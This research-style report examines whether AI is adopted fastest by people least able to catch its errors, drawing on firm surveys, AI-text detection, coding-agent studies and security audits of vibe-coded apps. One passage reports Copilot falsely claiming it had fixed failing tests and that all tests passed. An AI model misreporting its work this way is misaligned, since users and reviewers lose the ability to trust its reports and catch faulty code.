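Anthropic sorts conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, where the user works on the task with the AI. Augmentation made up 53% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

People in rich countries use Claude more, but people in countries with low use delegate more of what they do with it. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 found that the difference in delegation remained after adjusting for the kinds of task. The adjustment matters because coding, which people often delegate, made up over half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide. The June 2026 edition repeats the finding for lower-income economies, citing the earlier work, and adds that the share of their work people think AI can do is about 10 percentage points lower in richer countries.

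This seems to conflict with the view that people delegate where they can check. If richer countries have more people able to check AI output, we would expect them to delegate more. Instead, they seem to use AI more often but delegate less. However, users who delegate can still check the work, since they can give one instruction and then read the result line by line. Heavy use can also outweigh a lower rate of delegation. If people in one country had ten times as many conversations per person as people in another, and delegated 40% of them rather than 60%, they would still delegate almost seven times as many tasks per person.

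Experienced users show a similar pattern. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over tasks outright, and their conversations were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, depending on the statistical adjustments. They may have learned to supervise the AI better, or people who were bad at it may have stopped using it. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so a conversation could count as a success despite an error that neither Claude nor the user noticed.

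### The pace of institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor set out the broadest version of the view that resources and rules hold AI back. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change limits AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found faster ways to test drugs.

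Curl and colleagues expect AI to spread slowly through legal practice for similar reasons. They write that better models have not yet produced more reliable legal products because it takes time to adapt workflows and teach users. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that the framework holds unless there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

This position is mainly about AI's effects, which can lag far behind its use. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic system while its patients regularly ask a chatbot about their symptoms. So institutions could well determine how quickly AI brings benefits without controlling when individuals begin to rely on it.

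In the same November 2026 article, Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The remark is about performance, not adoption, but it suggests that programmers may have adopted AI early because it was good at their work, not because they could check it. Translation could help separate the two explanations, since someone who can't read Portuguese can't easily check a Portuguese translation. People use AI to translate anyway, both at work and in private, which suggests that good performance can be enough for people to adopt it.

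### Code that runs and chatbots that need no setup

Supporters of the original claim can reply that running code is an easy but weak check. A user will notice a spreadsheet formula that fails, but one that misses the last row can still return a plausible total. A login page can work for every customer and still let in an attacker. Seeing code run reassures beginners and experts alike, but only the experts know what else to look for. In their own laboratory, Madan and colleagues are happy for AI to write code that updates the group's website, but they warn against using it for data analysis when a researcher is still learning the skill, because people who rely on it too much may be unable to identify its errors.

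The argument from resources has a similar gap. It applies to an insurer rebuilding its claims department, but a tenant can paste an eviction notice into a free chatbot in a minute, without preparing data or training staff. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students were on holiday and casual users were joining. Anthropic found that conversations shift at weekends from business letters and slides towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. No employer is liable for those answers, and usually no colleague reads them.

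Even among professionals, a lack of money or knowledge can encourage adoption. A participant in Yu and Talwalkar's study described public health and welfare as chronically underfunded and understaffed, which gives people there a reason to try AI. The researchers also suggest that journalists may be more open to using AI for research because they often cover subjects outside their expertise, while specialists in law and medicine may be less inclined to because they trust their own judgement. The study's sixteen interviews are too few to show how common either pattern is, but both fit the original claim better than the case against it.

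## Use of AI by firm size, education and country

American firms with 250 or more employees are nearly twice as likely to use AI as firms with fewer than five. If larger firms are better able to oversee AI use, this is evidence against the idea that adoption is highest where oversight is weakest. Whether small firms are adopting AI faster than large ones depends on how growth is measured. The evidence on education and country is more mixed, and there is little survey evidence on whether small firms check for errors less.

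### Firms of different sizes

The best official figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to 1.2 million businesses with employees, 200,000 at a time. It asks whether each business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 the question ended "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), the bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in October 2026 because of an executive order.

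The first change made a large difference. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, found that reported use rose 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing between the old series and the new one. The second change seems to have had little effect. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) puts AI use among all firms at 24.6% in the last survey before that change, and at 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

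In early May 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison's averages of the six surveys up to 4 October are higher for both groups.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
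| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms use AI slightly more than firms with 5 to 19 employees, so adoption doesn't rise steadily with size. Under the old question, the pattern was a clear U, with the highest rates among the largest and smallest firms. Allen suggests that firm age may partly explain this, since young firms are active AI users and tend to be small.

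A large firm is also more likely to count as a user simply because it has more workers. Suppose every worker independently has a 1% chance of using AI. The chance of having at least one user is then 3% for a firm of three and 92% for a firm of 250. The Census question is about the business as a whole, so the real distortion is probably much smaller. But the 40.7% doesn't mean that large firms do 1.75 times as much of their work with AI as the smallest firms do.

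Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a longer set of Census questions to study how firms use AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and these firms employed 32% of workers. Among the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, and sales and marketing was the most common function. Two-thirds used AI only to help people with their tasks, so a person was present who might notice an error.

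Workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms. Since only 18% of firms used it in a business function, at least 5% had workers using AI but did not use it in any business function. Those firms employed at least 9% of workers. A firm that doesn't regard itself as using AI is unlikely to have a procedure for checking it. These figures come from the roughly 10% of firms that responded, about 117,000 businesses, according to a poster on the study by Bonney and colleagues.

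### Which firms are adopting faster

Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. It has since grown among the smallest firms. The May figures in the table come from the loan marketplace LendingTree's analysis of the Census data, and the July figures come from an analysis by the office company WeWork, reported by Poets&Quants for Undergrads (2026).

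| | Early May | July | Average to 4 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 employees | 19.0% | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| 250 or more employees | 37.3% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| Gap in percentage points | 18.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 |
| Large firms' rate divided by small firms' | 1.96 | 1.87 | 1.75 |

From May to October, AI use rose by 23% among the smallest firms and by 9% among the largest. The smallest firms also gained more percentage points (4.3 against 3.4). However, only about 440 of the survey's roughly 20,000 responses (about 2%) come from firms with 250 or more employees. A single survey of that many firms has a margin of error of four or five points, so the narrowing of the gap could easily be noise.

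Over a longer period, AI use has grown at about the same relative rate in large and small firms, but large firms have gained roughly twice as many percentage points. Willison puts large firms' use at around 30% in the first six-survey average after the November change, so it had grown by about a third by October. Kent Applied's national figures, averaged over the same periods, rose by 30%, from 17.9% to 23.3%. These figures mostly describe small firms, because about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees.

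The same disagreement between measures appears in other countries. *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), from the International Council for Small Business (ICSB), gives figures for 2023 and 2025 across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The last three columns are calculated from those figures.

| Firms | 2023 | 2025 | Relative growth | Points gained | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
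| Small | 7.0% | 17.5% | 150% | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| Medium | 13.6% | 29.5% | 117% | 15.9 | 2.7 |
| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% | 71% | 21.7 | 2.5 |

AI use grew fastest among small firms in relative terms, but slowest in percentage points. Neither measure is ideal, because new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Relative growth favours groups at the start of the curve, while percentage-point growth favours groups in the middle. The odds, or the number of users for every non-user, are a fairer measure because they grow at a constant rate along a standard S-curve. They grew only slightly faster among small firms, from about 8 users per 100 non-users to 21, than among large firms, from 44 to 109.

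The SBA Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (September 2025) estimated that small American firms trailed large ones by about a year in adopting AI. The OECD figures imply a longer delay, since the adoption rate among small firms in 2025 was still far below the rate large firms had reached in 2023.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also finds that paid AI is spreading fastest among large and medium-sized businesses, using records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Adoption varies much more by industry than by firm size, with information and finance companies at the top and construction, hotels and restaurants at the bottom. This fits the view that AI adoption rises with money and skill. But Ramp's records miss free chatbots, which a firm with no money to spare would be most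 likely to use.

Projecting any of these trends far ahead would be unwise. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) calculated that, if growth continued at the same pace, firms with one to four employees would take about 15 years to reach 25% AI use. They reached 23.3% within two years, although the broader survey question accounts for some of the rise.

### Why other surveys give much higher figures

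Some surveys suggest that most small businesses already use AI. In a survey by the payroll company Gusto, two-thirds of small business owners said they did (O'Bannon, 2026, *Small Business Owners Are More Confident in Their Own Companies*). A 2025 US Chamber of Commerce survey found that 58% of small businesses used generative AI, up from 40% in 2024, according to GovCIO Media's *SBA Sees AI as the ‘Great Equalizer’ for Small Businesses*.

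Much of the difference between estimates of AI use comes from which firms respond. In a recent OECD survey, 61% of small and medium-sized firms used at least one AI application. The OECD's official statistics for 2025 give 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. The survey reached firms through online platforms, so its respondents were more digitally advanced than most (Inc. Arabia, 2026). A payroll software company's customers may also be more digitally advanced than other small firms.

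Measured adoption also depends on the survey question. An owner who asked ChatGPT for a slogan last spring counts as an AI user in one survey, but not in one that asks what the business did in the last two weeks. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) argued that the old Census question was too narrow. The reported rate jumped when the bureau broadened the question, which suggests that the criticism had merit. Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives Ramp's figure for September as 55.9%, more than twice the Census rate.

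Some surveys count workers instead of firms. Allen compares three results from the end of 2025: 18% of firms used AI, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work, and 78% of the workforce worked for a firm that used AI in some form. All three could be accurate, because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the employees.

Surveys that ask small and large firms the same question usually find higher AI use at large firms. The high figures for small firms don't come from such comparisons, so they don't show that small firms lead. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found more use at younger firms, which tend to be small, but also at more productive ones.

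The Census survey also leaves out self-employed people without employees, who have no colleague to catch a mistake. They don't seem to be ahead in adopting AI either. JPMorganChase found from payments data that small businesses with employees consistently adopted AI at higher rates than those without, whatever their revenue.

### Job advertisements and consumer complaints

The strongest evidence that small firms and less educated people use AI more comes from their writing. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI-written text appeared in 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 304 million LinkedIn job advertisements and two sets of press releases. The data run from January 2022 to September 2024.

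Their method relies on words that AI uses more than people do. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, gives the example of "meticulous", which became about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence of the peer reviews for a 2024 machine-learning conference. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences, 11% of AI-written ones and 3% of the sentences in a new batch. Then about 20% of the batch is AI-written, because 80% of 1% plus 20% of 11% is 3%. The researchers looked for the share that best fitted many such words together. The method can estimate how much of a large collection is AI-written, but it cannot identify which individual texts AI wrote.

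AI had written or heavily modified only 3–4% of the text in job advertisements from all firms. Among firms that posted at most two vacancies a year, the share by October 2023 was 11.1% for those with fewer employees than the median and 6.2% for the rest. The difference by age was larger, with a share of 14.1% for small firms founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980.

This seems to contradict the Census figures, but a firm can use AI for its one job advertisement of the year and nothing else. Large firms have less need of it because they have recruitment staff and often reuse old advertisements. Indeed's Hiring Lab found the opposite pattern for mentions of AI in advertisements. Nearly half of the largest 1% of firms mentioned it in 2025, compared with 1.3% of firms in the smallest third, although a firm with thousands of vacancies has more opportunities to do so. An owner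 who knows the job can also easily check an advertisement, so AI use here is weak evidence about uncaught errors.

The consumer complaints are a closer test of the original claim, because people might otherwise have asked an adviser for help with them. By the third quarter of 2024, AI accounted for 19.9% of the text from areas where the share of adults with a bachelor's degree was below the state median, and 17.4% from areas where it was above. The gap was wider within highly urban areas (21.4% against 17.8%). But people outside these urban areas used AI less (10.9% against 18.2%), so adoption was not always higher where expert help was scarce.

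The 2.5-point gap between areas is small. When Liang and colleagues tested the method on complaints with a known share of AI text, its estimates were about 2 points too high. That error was nearly the same at every level close to these results, so it should cancel out when comparing two groups if the method works equally well on both. It may not, because detection methods can mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI text.

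The method also struggles to detect AI text that a person has heavily edited. If people with more education rewrite more of what AI gives them, they will appear to use it less than they do, and this could alone explain the gap. Like the comparison of countries by Tully and colleagues, the finding describes places, so it can't show whether the residents who used AI were the ones without degrees.

These results are also early. AI's share of the text rose steeply in 2023 and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that either most willing users had already adopted AI or its writing had become harder to detect. The first explanation is less likely for firms, since the Census figures kept growing, and newer models may well be even harder to detect by their vocabulary.

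### Workers in different jobs

Surveys of workers suggest that AI use at work is highest in professional jobs. Allen's note has no breakdown by education or income, but industry is a rough guide to both. In November 2025, 21% of workers in hotels and restaurants used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 62% in professional services, 63% in finance and 70% in the information sector.

This could be consistent with the consumer complaints. The kind of job largely determines whether AI is useful at work, and jobs that involve writing and analysis tend to go to people with degrees. People with less education may have more use for AI outside work, because fewer of them can write a formal complaint with confidence or pay someone to do it. A cook, for example, has little use for a chatbot in the kitchen but may want one when a bank refuses a refund. However, complaints are only one kind of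 private use, and the gap between areas was small.

### Public-sector workers in South Africa and elsewhere

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in March 2025. The share who had used generative AI was 84% in South Africa, 70% in the United States, 65% in seven EU countries and 55% in the United Kingdom. If poorer countries have less capacity to check AI, South Africa's lead supports the claim that AI is adopted fastest where its errors are least likely to be caught. Anthropic's data on Claude suggest the opposite, since people in richer countries use it more.

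The South African respondents were much younger. 52% of them were under 30, compared with 12% of the British respondents. Age can explain only about 6 points of the 29-point gap in AI use. If each age group in both countries used AI at its average rate across the whole survey, use would be about 72% in South Africa and 66% in Britain. More of the South Africans also worked in technology or supervised others, which would explain perhaps another 2 or 3 points.

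A harder problem is that the researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and did not weight the results to match each country's workforce. A South African nurse or teacher who takes paid online surveys in English may be much less typical of their colleagues than a British one.

South African respondents also reported the most formal oversight. Just over half said their organisation had adopted AI, compared with 36% in Britain and 19% in the EU, and nearly half said they knew of their country's AI policy framework. Only 8% of British respondents said they had heard of the British government's framework for generative AI. However, people may claim to know documents they have never seen. Nearly 30% of the South Africans said they knew the British framework, as did 9% of the Americans, slightly more than in Britain.

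In the EU, 65% of respondents had used generative AI, but only 19% worked for an organisation that had adopted any kind of AI. Many were presumably using tools their employer had not chosen and might not know about. More than half of all respondents across the four regions said there was not enough guidance.

In the public sector, the workers with the fewest resources, those in social welfare and housing, were the least likely of any profession to have used generative AI. Only 49% had, compared with 88% in technology. One participant in Yu and Talwalkar's study had expected underfunding to give welfare workers a reason to try AI. If it does, other obstacles seem to outweigh it.

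### Training, rules and checking

Surveys of how people check AI output are much weaker than surveys of adoption. The largest is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It covered 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to TechInformed. According to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 66% of employees relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% made mistakes in their work because of AI. Only 47% said they had received AI training, and 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

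The 66% figure doesn't measure how much output went unchecked, because someone who once pasted in an AI summary without reading it might give the same answer as someone who never checks anything.

Reported mistakes are an even poorer guide. In the country summaries from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) survey, 57% of Australian employees relied on AI without evaluating its accuracy, below the global figure, but 59% said AI had led them to make mistakes, slightly above the global figure. Counts of recorded errors depend partly on how much people check, so Australians may have reported more mistakes partly because they checked more. New Zealanders were lower than Australians on both measures, at 51% and 46%.

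The best evidence on small firms comes from the OECD's survey on generative AI and the SME workforce. It covered more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, in late 2024. Among firms using generative AI, a third or fewer were training staff, setting internal guidelines or researching the legal issues.

That sounds low, but the survey did not include large firms. The Melbourne figures of 47% for training and 40% for workplace policies are higher, as we'd expect if large firms do more. But they are shares of employees rather than firms, and come from a different set of countries. Training and rules are only indirect signs of checking, because staff at a small firm can read everything AI drafts without having a written policy.

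### How much worse small firms would have to be at checking

The firm-size data contradict the claim about levels of adoption and give only limited support to the claim about speed. Uncaught errors could still be more common in small firms' work if those firms miss a large enough share of their errors. Suppose AI-using firms of every size do the same share of their work with AI and get errors at the same rate. The largest firms are 1.75 times as likely to use AI as the smallest, so a piece of work from the smallest firms is more likely to contain an uncaught error only if those firms miss errors at more than 1.75 times the largest firms' rate. If the largest firms missed 20% of errors, the smallest would have to miss more than 35%.

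Small firms would have to miss a much larger share of errors than large firms to produce as many uncaught errors in total. Firms with fewer than 50 employees have about 27% of American workers, and firms with at least 250 have 56%. If work is proportional to the number of workers, the large firms do about 3.7 times as much work with AI. If large firms missed 20% of errors, small firms would have to miss about 75% to match their total.

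Both thresholds depend heavily on how much firms use AI, which adoption figures don't measure. If small adopters used AI for twice the share of their work that large adopters do, the thresholds would halve, to about 17% and 37%. Small firms could then check slightly better than large ones and still have more uncaught errors per piece of work.

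## Programmers, beginners and people who build software without reading the code

Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI. Because many of them publish their code, researchers can estimate how much of it AI wrote instead of relying on surveys. Newcomers let AI write a larger share of their code than veterans do, which fits the claim that AI spreads fastest among people less able to catch its errors. But people who know a task well give more of it at a time to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code with little supervision. The most direct evidence of uncaught errors comes from software that people build by telling an AI what they want, often without reading the code.

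### How much code AI writes for newcomers and veterans

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 30 million commits, or saved changes to code, by 160,097 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. About 100,000 of them were in the United States, and the rest were in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. The data run from 2019 to the end of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

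The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, or self-contained blocks of code. They took human-written examples from 2018, before AI could write useful code, and added some later ones. One AI model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from that description. Because the two functions did the same job, the classifier had to learn how AI writes code rather than what people use AI for.

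By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of American developers' Python functions. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and the most experienced developers for 27%. An earlier version of the paper behind these estimates (Daniotti and colleagues, 2025) put the newcomers' share at 41% and the most experienced developers' at 28%, so the size of the gap depends somewhat on the method.

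Experience here means years since a person's first recorded activity on GitHub, so someone who programmed at a bank for 20 years and joined the site last month counts as a beginner. Mixing some veterans in with the beginners probably makes the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

Another problem could make the gap look too large. The classifier sometimes mistakes human code for AI code, and the researchers correct for this with the formula

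y = (d − f) / (t − f)

where y is the estimated share of AI-written functions, d the share the classifier flags, t the share of AI functions it flags correctly, and f the share of human functions it flags by mistake. Suppose it flags 95% of AI functions, 5% of human ones and 38.3% of the functions in newcomers' code. The formula then gives 37%. But it uses the same f for everyone. If beginners write plain, textbook-like code that resembles AI's, and the classifier wrongly flags 15% of it, the true share would be only 29%, close to the veterans' figure.

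Evidence from companies makes it less likely that the gap is only an error of this kind. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments involving 4,867 developers in total. The companies gave a random subset of these developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt it.

### Whether beginners gain less because they check less

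Daniotti and colleagues also compared each developer's output when they used AI less and when they used it more. An increase from no AI use to the American average of 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. Experienced developers accounted for the entire increase. Their commits rose by 6.2%, while the effect for early-career developers was not statistically significant. "Beginners hardly benefit at all," Daniotti says in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

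Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found that less experienced developers gained more from the assistant. Overall, developers who had it completed 26% more tasks. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, but it comes from randomised experiments, whereas Daniotti and colleagues could only observe people who chose when to use AI. The studies are also hard to compare because one counted tasks and the other counted commits, and a task may take one commit or many.

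Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers may benefit more because they are quicker to interpret AI's code and spot its mistakes. That would support the claim that the heaviest users catch fewer errors, but the study didn't measure code quality. The lack of a gain in beginners' commits could also be a sign of good checking, because carefully reading everything AI wrote would take up the time it saved.

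Because newcomers use AI more than veterans, their code would have 37% more uncaught AI errors per function even if AI made errors equally often for both groups and both caught the same share. The actual miss rates are unknown, but if newcomers missed 40% of errors and veterans missed 20%, newcomers' code would have 2.7 times as many uncaught AI errors per function.

### Experienced developers and coding agents

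The pattern changes when AI does more than suggest the next few lines. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations that use Cursor, a programming tool with both autocomplete and an agent. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's newsletter summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, reports that less experienced workers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions, but that developers accepted the agent's code 6% more often for each additional 6.6 years of work experience.

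Accepting more code is different from delegating more work, and could mean that experienced developers check less. But they were also more likely to have the agent plan a change before making it, and people who planned first accepted more of its code. This suggests experienced developers gave better instructions and got better code.

That explanation fits designers less well. They accepted the agent's code 14% more often than software engineers did, though they probably didn't give better technical instructions. They may have asked for simpler things, such as changes to a page's appearance, or they may have been less able to see what was wrong. The acceptance rate doesn't show which.

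Sarkar also compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not. After the agent became the default, the organisations with access merged 39% more code per week, with no significant difference over six months in how often they reversed changes. This is reassuring about errors that people notice, but the reversal rate does not capture security flaws that nobody has discovered.

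Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives more direct evidence on delegation. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's apparent knowledge of the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who knew exactly what a bookkeeping script must do could count as an expert.

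Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command, while each expert instruction led to about 12. Experts' instructions led to more actions in every kind of work and at every level of task value. After adjustment for kind of work, task value, month, the user's occupation and the AI model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top. So experts seem to delegate more per instruction, but the figures do not measure how closely they read the results.

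Experts also got better results. Sessions by novices ended in what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Sessions abandoned this way don't lead to the release of faulty software.

There are two reasons for caution. Claude's rating of expertise depended partly on what users asked it to verify and how often they corrected it, so people who checked its work well were more likely to be rated as experts. A session counted as "verified" if it showed evidence such as a passing test, a saved change or a satisfied user, and a program with a serious security flaw can easily have all three.

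### Who runs the tests

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, based on 9,427 pull requests written with coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared project's code. Many projects run automatic tests on each one, and developers can see the results before merging it.

The researchers measured experience by how many of a project's pull requests a developer had written or reviewed. They classed the top fifth as "core" developers and the rest as "peripheral". The two groups used agents at similar rates, although a few peripheral developers used them far more than anyone else.

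| | Peripheral developers | Core developers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted pull requests | 5,759 | 1,060 |
| Edited by a developer before acceptance | 23.5% | 28.3% |
| Merged without any automatic check | 19.1% | 11.2% |

Peripheral developers account for about 90% of the merges without checks, but they also account for 84% of all accepted pull requests, so they are over-represented by only about six percentage points.

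Oversight can weaken over repeated exchanges with an AI agent. In one case, a peripheral developer asked GitHub's Copilot agent to update some tests, and the project's automatic checks failed. Copilot falsely reported that it had fixed the problem and that all the tests passed. The developer kept replying that the tests were failing, without saying why, and eventually accepted the change with two checks still failing. In another case, a core developer corrected the formatting of Copilot's code and tidied up its tests until every check passed.

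A veteran engineer who occasionally fixes a bug in someone else's project would count as peripheral in this data, so peripheral developers are not necessarily unskilled. Some projects may also have no automatic checks to run, and peripheral developers may be more common in those. The data end in August 2025 and cover only projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so they leave out most hobby projects, where checking is probably weaker.

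For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. They found that these developers kept control of their agents rather than leaving them to build software unsupervised. This supports the view that experts can delegate a lot and still check the work, but the study relied partly on self-reports.

Many programmers distrust AI's output. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, 46% of developers in a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow did not trust it, and 66% complained of answers that were "almost right". But even experienced developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. In an early 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, they took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well, yet believed it had made them faster.

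### Software that its makers may never read

In 2025, people began to use the term *vibe coding* for building software by describing to an AI agent, in plain language, what the software should do and leaving most of the technical decisions to the agent. Lovable, a company whose product works this way, had more than eight million users by early 2026 and reported over 100,000 new applications a day, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026).

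These figures don't measure how many people release software without reading the code. Some of Lovable's users are professionals, and many applications never go online. Of the 8,695 web applications that Deng and colleagues collected, 984 (11%) were open to the public. At that rate, Lovable's users would put about 11,000 new applications online every day. The real number could well be lower, because the researchers had excluded very small and poorly documented projects.

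To find vibe-coded applications, the researchers searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project's files. They kept projects in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code. They then randomly chose 200 of the public web applications for a security audit.

Two AI agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Removing the many duplicates, and any flaws that AI had not introduced, left 2,125. Another agent then tried to exploit each flaw harmlessly, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed these and confirmed 1,186.

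91% of the applications had at least one confirmed flaw, and they averaged about six each. Two-thirds of the flaws were critical or high severity. The main kinds were broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't; injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a program; and faulty login checks. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information.

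This is a rare direct count of uncaught errors, since every application was already online. But the researchers did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so the 91% doesn't show that AI makes software less secure. It also doesn't show that beginners were responsible, because a professional who had an agent write all the code and then read every line would also meet the 90% rule.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports similar problems from a smaller check, an automatic scan of seven early-stage products. Unsafe handling of users' input, insecure file operations and exposed passwords or keys made up more than 70% of the findings. Seven products are too few to estimate a flaw rate.

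Deng and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the flaws. Asking the agent for software that is ready for real users and giving it built-in security safeguards worked best, though neither removed the risk entirely. Experts may therefore get fewer errors as well as catch more of them, because they know what production software needs and are more likely to ask for it. Built-in safeguards could help everyone, including people who have never heard of injection attacks. Lovable already offers a scan that looks for security problems and can fix them automatically.

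### How a working program can leak data

Suppose a physiotherapist has an AI agent build a website where patients can see their appointments. To test it, she logs in as a patient and opens a page whose address ends in 41. The page shows the right date and time. Behind it, the code sends this request to the database:

`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE id = 41`

If the patient changes the 41 in the address to 42, the site will show someone else's appointment, perhaps with the reason for the visit. The code checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the appointment belongs to them. A safer request adds one condition:

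`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE id = 41 AND patient_id = 7`

Here 7 stands for the patient who has logged in. The two versions look identical to anyone who opens only their own appointments. To tell them apart, the physiotherapist would have to log in as one patient, request another's record and check whether the software refuses. That takes a minute and no programming, but she has to know the problem can exist.

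A flaw of this kind exposed the data of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in January 2026. Its founder had written on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads.

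Supabase, the database service that Moltbook used, lets websites publish this type of key if a setting called row-level security limits which records each visitor can reach. Moltbook lacked that protection, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole database. It contained 1.5 million access tokens, which would let an attacker take over agents' accounts, along with private messages and about 35,000 email addresses.

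Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the problem in stages over about three hours. After the first fix, Wiz's researchers could still edit other people's posts. They also found more exposed tables, including one with the email addresses of people who had signed up for a future product. So even someone who knew about the flaw and wanted to fix it could miss part of it.

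Other people bore much of the risk. Some of the private messages contained keys to users' OpenAI accounts, which an attacker could have used at their expense. Experienced programmers also misconfigure databases, so this incident alone doesn't show that vibe coding makes such errors more likely. Wiz sells security services and has an interest in publicising such cases.

### Whether people notice insecure code

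Audits find flaws after release, but they can't show whether the person who built the software would have noticed them. Early research on AI programming assistants gave some reason to doubt that they would. According to Deng and colleagues, Pearce and colleagues found security flaws in about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot wrote for tasks chosen because such flaws were likely. A developer might still have found and fixed them before using the code.

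In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues asked participants to complete security-related programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their instructions wrote code with fewer flaws.

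The assistant used an early OpenAI model, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often today's AI writes insecure code. The overconfidence may persist with newer models, because code that runs on the first try can reassure people even when it is insecure.

### Whether AI makes it harder to learn to check

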